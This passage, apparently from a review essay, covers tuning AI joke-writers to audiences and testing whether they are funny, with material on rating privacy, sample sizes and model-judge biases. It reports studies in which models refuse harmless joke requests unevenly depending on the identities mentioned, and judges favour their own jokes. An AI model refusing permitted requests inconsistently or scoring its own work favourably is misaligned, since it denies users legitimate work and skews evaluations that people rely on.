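This is a serious difficulty, because popular jokes suit people with unusual tastes badly, so these people have the most to gain from tuning. But the result compares unusual people with typical ones, so it doesn't show whether tuning helps an unusual person, which is what a builder needs to know. Some people may also look unusual only because they rate carelessly, and no method can predict random answers. Asking people to rate the same jokes twice would help to separate careless raters from people with unusual tastes.

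Records of what people laugh at can also reveal things such as their politics or their attitude to religion. FedHumor reduces this risk by keeping the ratings on the user's device, but the changes it sends to the central computer still depend on those ratings. Collecting fewer ratings is a simpler protection. Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many ratings a person had given and how well the methods predicted their other ratings, and suggest that people who share less data are unlikely to get much worse results.

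However, their finding is only a correlation, and people who rate a lot may differ in other ways from people who rate little. For jokes, Higashi's predictions improved only slightly when the number of ratings went from 20 to 50. To protect privacy, a system could therefore stop at 20 ratings with little loss of accuracy, or use only the current conversation and delete the record afterwards.

### Limits on what tuning may change

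Some people enjoy jokes that demean others, and a system that maximised their amusement would tell them more of these. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that dark humour can relax people's norms against prejudice and make them more tolerant of discrimination. If so, jokes that amuse one person may harm the people they are about. Training can also take a preference further than any example in the data, as it did with the model that learned to write empty summaries.

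A builder could have a model refuse certain jokes, but models don't apply such limits evenly. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write jokes from one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. They used 80 forms of request, some harmless and some openly malicious. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for a wealthy person's jokes about the poor than for the reverse. The gap was 58.8 points for GPT-4o and 3.8 points for Grok 4.

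Some of this difference is defensible, since mocking people with less power often does more harm. But the speaker's identity affected the models' judgments even when it should have been irrelevant. Kim and colleagues gave the models a joke about a group that neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to, and asked whether the speaker meant well. When a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models called the intent malicious 73.1% of the time, compared with 44.3% when a Black speaker told it to a White listener.

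The models refused 15.6 percentage points less often when the speaker was blind than when the request didn't mention a speaker. A personal profile used for tuning may contain the same kind of information. A system that stores the fact that a user is blind, in order to avoid visual jokes, might also write jokes for that user that it would refuse to write for other people.

Kim and colleagues argue that a fair model should refuse malicious requests whichever group they target, and shouldn't block harmless jokes just because they mention an identity. When someone's intentions are unclear, it should ask for more context. They don't want every joke treated identically, because the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom.

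A builder could apply these ideas by separating the jokes a system is allowed to tell from the one it selects for a particular audience. Let *S* be the set of jokes the system would tell anyone who made the same request in the same circumstances. For audience *a*, it tells the joke *y* in *S* with the highest *u*(*y*, *a*), the chance that the joke amuses them. Personal information can make *S* smaller, for example when someone asks not to hear jokes about illness, but can't make it larger. So a person who loves dark humour can get the darkest jokes in *S*, but the system doesn't add cruel jokes about immigrants to *S* because someone has laughed at them before.

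This rule would exclude some good jokes. Gaut gives the example of a joke about the Irish, which can be affectionate when a friend tells it. The joke might be fine in a speech for an Irish family's reunion but not as a reply to a stranger. If the user explains the occasion in the request, that explanation counts as part of the circumstances. Users can lie about the occasion, so the system should give their explanation less weight when the joke would do serious harm if they were lying.

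The limit must also work in every language the system uses. Sharshar and colleagues collected jokes in English and Arabic and tested how well models recognised the harmful ones. GPT-5.2 missed 12% of the implicitly harmful text jokes in English and 28% of those in Arabic, while GPT-4o missed 21% and 53%. The same written rule could therefore let through more than twice as many such jokes in Arabic as in English.

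These figures depend on a broad definition of harm. One joke that Sharshar and colleagues classed as explicitly harmful is about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to study hard. It is crude, but it doesn't demean anyone. Removing all such jokes from *S* would deprive people who like rude puns without protecting anybody. It is better to let individual taste decide how crude the jokes can be and apply the fixed limit only to jokes that demean people.

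## Testing whether a system is funny to its audiences

Suppose a builder has two versions of a joke-writing system, one with a good fixed prompt and one that uses information about its listeners. To find out which is funnier, the builder has to show jokes from both to the system's intended audiences.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The builder should name the audiences before collecting any results, for example French teenagers and Texan churchgoers, and recruit people from each rather than rely on visitors to an open website, who may not resemble either group. Both versions then answer the same requests. In each comparison, a judge sees the two versions' jokes for one request, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the funnier. A version's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

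Judges should say whether each joke amused them as well as which they preferred, since one version of a system could win 70% of comparisons just because the other's jokes are bad. Questions about whether they understood a joke should come last, because analysing a joke can spoil it. Showing some judges the same pair again a week later helps to distinguish differences in taste from inconsistent answers.

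Judges shouldn't see each other's votes either. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two Japanese websites for Oogiri, a game in which players give funny answers to a set topic. One site shows how many votes an answer already has, which may favour early and popular answers. The other hides the counts while voting is open. When collecting their own ratings, Sakabe and colleagues made sure nobody rated two answers to the same topic. This is sensible when people rate jokes one at a time, because one joke can make the next on the same subject seem stale.

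The version with the fixed prompt should be as strong as the builder can make it. It should use the same model and write as many drafts as the tuned version, or the tuned version may win only because it had more attempts. Another check is to show people jokes that the tuned version wrote from somebody else's profile. If they like these as much as jokes written from their own, the system isn't matching jokes to people.

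The builder should report each audience separately, because an overall win rate can hide a smaller audience that preferred the fixed prompt.

### How many comparisons it takes

If neither version is funnier, each should win about half the time, but chance will push the result a little above or below 50%. The number of comparisons needed to detect a real difference is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

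Here *d* is how far the true win rate is from 50%, written as a fraction. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (counting both directions), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A true win rate of 55% makes *d* 0.05 and *n* about 780. The table gives other cases.

| What the builder wants to show | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|
| One version wins 60% of the time in an audience | About 195 |
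| One version wins 55% of the time in an audience | About 780 |
| The versions are within five points of an even split, if they are in fact equal | About 1,050 |
| The win rate is 55% in one audience and 50% in another | About 1,560 in each |

The third row matters most to someone who hopes one fixed prompt can serve everybody, because they need to show that the tuned version is hardly any better. Failing to find a difference doesn't show this. With 60 comparisons, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true win rate from 37% to 63%.

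The same caution applies to *The Roast of GPT4o* (Lemmens, Genette and colleagues, 2026). People rated snippets of celebrity roasts without knowing whether a comedian or GPT-4o had written them, and the study found no significant difference between the two. This is a good result for GPT-4o, but the two could still differ by up to the survey's margin of error.

Any benefit from tuning is probably so small that only a large test would reliably detect it. In the earlier estimate for Jester, the improvement from adding 100 of a person's own ratings corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, counting cases where the ratings don't change the choice of joke as half a win. A test with 60 comparisons would detect that advantage only about 15% of the time.

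The figures in the table also assume that the comparisons are independent, but answers from one person tend to be alike. If 39 people judge 20 pairs each, and the correlation between one person's answers is only 0.05, the 780 comparisons give about as much information as 400 independent ones. It is better to recruit more people and have each judge fewer pairs. The builder also needs many different requests, because 780 comparisons of the same ten pairs of jokes mostly show which version did better on those ten.

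Testing more audiences also makes a false positive more likely. With ten audiences and no real differences, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" result by luck. A builder who gets a surprising result from one audience should repeat the test with new people from that audience.

### Small panels and automatic rankings

Most published tests are much smaller than this. Ajayi and Mitra trained a small model, HumorGen, on jokes in six comic voices and tested it by asking three people to judge 60 pairs of jokes. All three agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs. If ties weren't allowed, three people choosing at random would all agree on 25%.

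Ajayi and Mitra also compared these votes with those of a model judge, Llama 3.3 70B. The model matched the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%) and individual votes 52.4% of the time. The margin of error on the 58.3% is 13 points, so a judge that guessed could easily do as well, though Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as well above chance.

This weakens HumorGen's main result, third place among 15 models in a ranking by the same judge. That judge also selected the jokes HumorGen was trained on, so HumorGen may have learned to match its preferences. A second model judge, which was not used to select the jokes, produced a similar overall ranking. This makes it less likely that one judge's preferences fully explain the result, but it doesn't show whether people would agree.

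HumorRank, the later tournament by Ajayi and Mitra, is a more careful attempt to rank models automatically. Two model judges each made 25,200 comparisons among nine models. On each of two sets of requests, the judges agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 possible pairs of models. Both placed GPT-5 first and a small Qwen model last, and they disagreed mainly about the models in the middle. On one set, GPT-5 won 84% of its comparisons and the small model won 6%.

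For this tournament, three master's students judged 90 pairs. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.416, and adding the Llama judge gave 0.432. So the judge disagreed with the students about as much as they disagreed with each other, which is the best evidence in the judge's favour. But all three students were fluent in English and had studied humour or language processing, so their votes are a poor guide to what French teenagers would choose.

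Automatic rankings like this can probably distinguish a very good joke-writer from a very bad one, but they are less reliable when the differences are small. *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) compared jokes on 50 themes by five models from the same family. A model judge ranked the five in exact order of size, while people found no significant difference overall. The human judges did prefer the largest model on the themes where they agreed with each other, so the model judge may have exaggerated a real difference. It was also much more influenced than people were by a joke's length and by which joke came first.

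### Models playing Cards Against Humanity

Two model judges can agree because both are right or because they share a bias. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cards Against LLMs*, using 4,947 rounds that people had played for fun in an online version of Cards Against Humanity. In each round, one player had picked the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five models then played every round twice, with the cards in a different random order each time.

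| Method of choosing a card | Matches with the player's choice |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% |
| The five models | 13% to 18% |
| The card that other players choose most often, ignoring the sentence | 19.1% |
| A statistical program trained on other players' choices | 19.8% |

The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all did better than chance but worse than a simple table of popular cards. This is a good reason to include popularity as a baseline in any test of tuning.

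It is hard to judge how low 18% is, because the data contain only one player's choice for each round and so can't show how often two players would agree.

The models agreed with each other more than with the players, choosing the same card 21% to 45% of the time. Fettach and colleagues suggest that the models have converged on a sense of humour of their own. Agreement alone doesn't prove this, because two models that always picked the players' overall favourite would also agree with each other every time and with any one player much less often. But such models should have matched the players at least as well as the popularity table did, and none of the tested models matched them that well.

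The topics of the chosen cards are more direct evidence of a difference in taste. Four of the five models picked cards about bodily functions 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for players. All five chose cards about politics and society about half as often as players did, although the prompt allowed them to be politically incorrect.

Some models also favoured cards in certain positions. DeepSeek's model tended to pick the third card, Grok 4 the last, and Claude the early ones. A program given only the cards' topics and positions, not the sentence, predicted 36% of Grok's choices and 17% of GPT-5.2's. Shuffling the cards and averaging the results can reduce the effect of position, but not a preference for jokes about bodily functions.

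### Do demographic groups differ?

Fettach and colleagues also checked whether the models matched some kinds of player better than others. They could link about half of the rounds to 824 players, some of whom had answered an optional survey about their gender, race, sexual orientation, politics and location. They found no substantial differences, but warned that they had too little data to detect small ones. These players supplied about three rounds each. A group of 100 would provide about 300 rounds, which leaves a margin of error of about four points on one model's match rate. That is nearly as large as the gap of about five points between the best and worst of the five models.

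The test measured how well the models matched each group's choices, and they could match every group equally poorly even if the groups had completely different tastes. If men and women never chose the same card, for example, a model could still match 15% of the men's choices and 15% of the women's. This result is therefore not evidence that demographics don't explain taste.

The result is evidence against a narrower claim, that these models have learned one group's sense of humour and work much worse for others. Researchers could test whether demographics explain taste by making a separate table of popular cards for each group and checking whether each table predicts that group's choices better than the table for everyone. For now, Rosenbusch and Visser's study is better evidence that demographics add little to predictions of amusement. Most of the card players were Western and had chosen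 to play a deliberately offensive game, so we can't tell from their choices how much taste differs between countries.

### How models rate Japanese jokes

The Oogiri study by Sakabe and colleagues shows how far model ratings can differ from human ones. It used answers to 200 topics. Some were written by people, some by models, and others were popular answers taken from a different topic. Four native Japanese speakers rated how funny each answer was from 0 to 4, and three models rated the same answers with the same instructions.

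| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Least popular human answer | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Popular answer to a different topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Answer by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |

People clearly separated good answers from bad ones, but the models gave both similar scores. GPT-4.1 and Claude also rated Gemini's answers above the most popular human ones, whereas people rated Gemini's much lower.

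Overall, the models' funniness ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. The average of four people's ratings is noisy, so no judge could have reached a correlation of 1, but that noise can't explain why Gemini gave 3.29 to answers unrelated to the topic.

Sakabe and colleagues offer a partial explanation. People's funniness ratings most closely followed how relatable they found an answer, while the models' funniness ratings most closely followed their ratings of its novelty. An answer borrowed from another topic is unexpected, so the models may have rated it as novel. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge Oogiri better, but a builder would need to check that with Japanese raters before relying on them.

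### Other biases in model judges

Model judges can also favour their own jokes. When Ajayi and Mitra tested judges for HumorRank, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke in 87.5% of comparisons, so the researchers rejected both. The evidence of bias is much stronger for Gemini, whose jokes won only 63% of the time when Llama was the judge, compared with 84% for GPT-5's. Each judge's own jokes appeared in only 40 comparisons, based on five headlines, so the small advantage GPT-5 gave its own jokes could easily be luck.

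The way a builder asks for a verdict also affects the result. In one of Ajayi and Mitra's trials, a judge scored jokes on four qualities, and 88.5% of the totals were exactly 70 out of 100. An early prompt for comparing pairs, which encouraged long reasoning, produced ties about 62% of the time. Ermakova and colleagues cite evidence that model judges tend to accept the premise of a question about humour, so asking a model what makes a joke funny is a bad way to find out whether the joke is funny.

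Models may also be more cautious than people about jokes about identity. Kim and colleagues had three experts and two models rate how socially sensitive such jokes were. When a privileged speaker joked about a marginalised listener, the experts' ratings rose by 0.58 points on a five-point scale, Llama's by 0.87 and GPT-4o's by 1.11. A developer who used GPT-4o to screen jokes might therefore reject some that the audience would accept.

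### The best case for a model judge

Toplyn and Amir report the most favourable result, from *JEST*, a test built from 80 short texts. Seven people who had written jokes for American television rated, from 0 to 3, how funny "typical American adults" would find each text. GPT-5.1 was given the same audience and scale, and its ratings agreed with the writers' combined rating at a weighted kappa of 0.74. Weighted kappa uses the same scale as alpha and counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

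This result is only limited support for using a model judge with a prompt that names the audience, because the combined rating came from just three of the seven writers. Toplyn and Amir selected those three because they spread their ratings most evenly over the scale. Alpha was 0.68 among the three and 0.40 among all seven. The writers were also predicting an audience's reaction, which the study didn't measure. Toplyn and Amir thought measuring laughter from live audiences would be the best method, but it would have cost too much.

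The task is easier than it sounds because some of the texts were deliberately not jokes, such as a bland remark about healthier school meals. The three writers' majority verdict was "not funny" for a quarter of the 80 texts. Given how their verdicts were distributed, a judge that gave those texts 0 and everything else 2 would score a kappa of about 0.75, slightly higher than GPT-5.1's, even though it couldn't tell a mild joke from a great one. GPT-5.1 may be able to, but its score doesn't show it. A fairer test would leave out the texts that aren't jokes and compare the model's choices with those of ordinary Americans.

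Automatic measures may be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a joke is stale. *Navigating the Joke Space* (Amir, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-written jokes, including 200 by GPT-5.4, with a million jokes from Reddit. The less a joke resembled the Reddit jokes, the more original three professional comedians tended to find it, with a correlation of 0.37. A builder could use a measure like this to discard the most familiar jokes, so that the judges have more time for the comparisons that only they can make.
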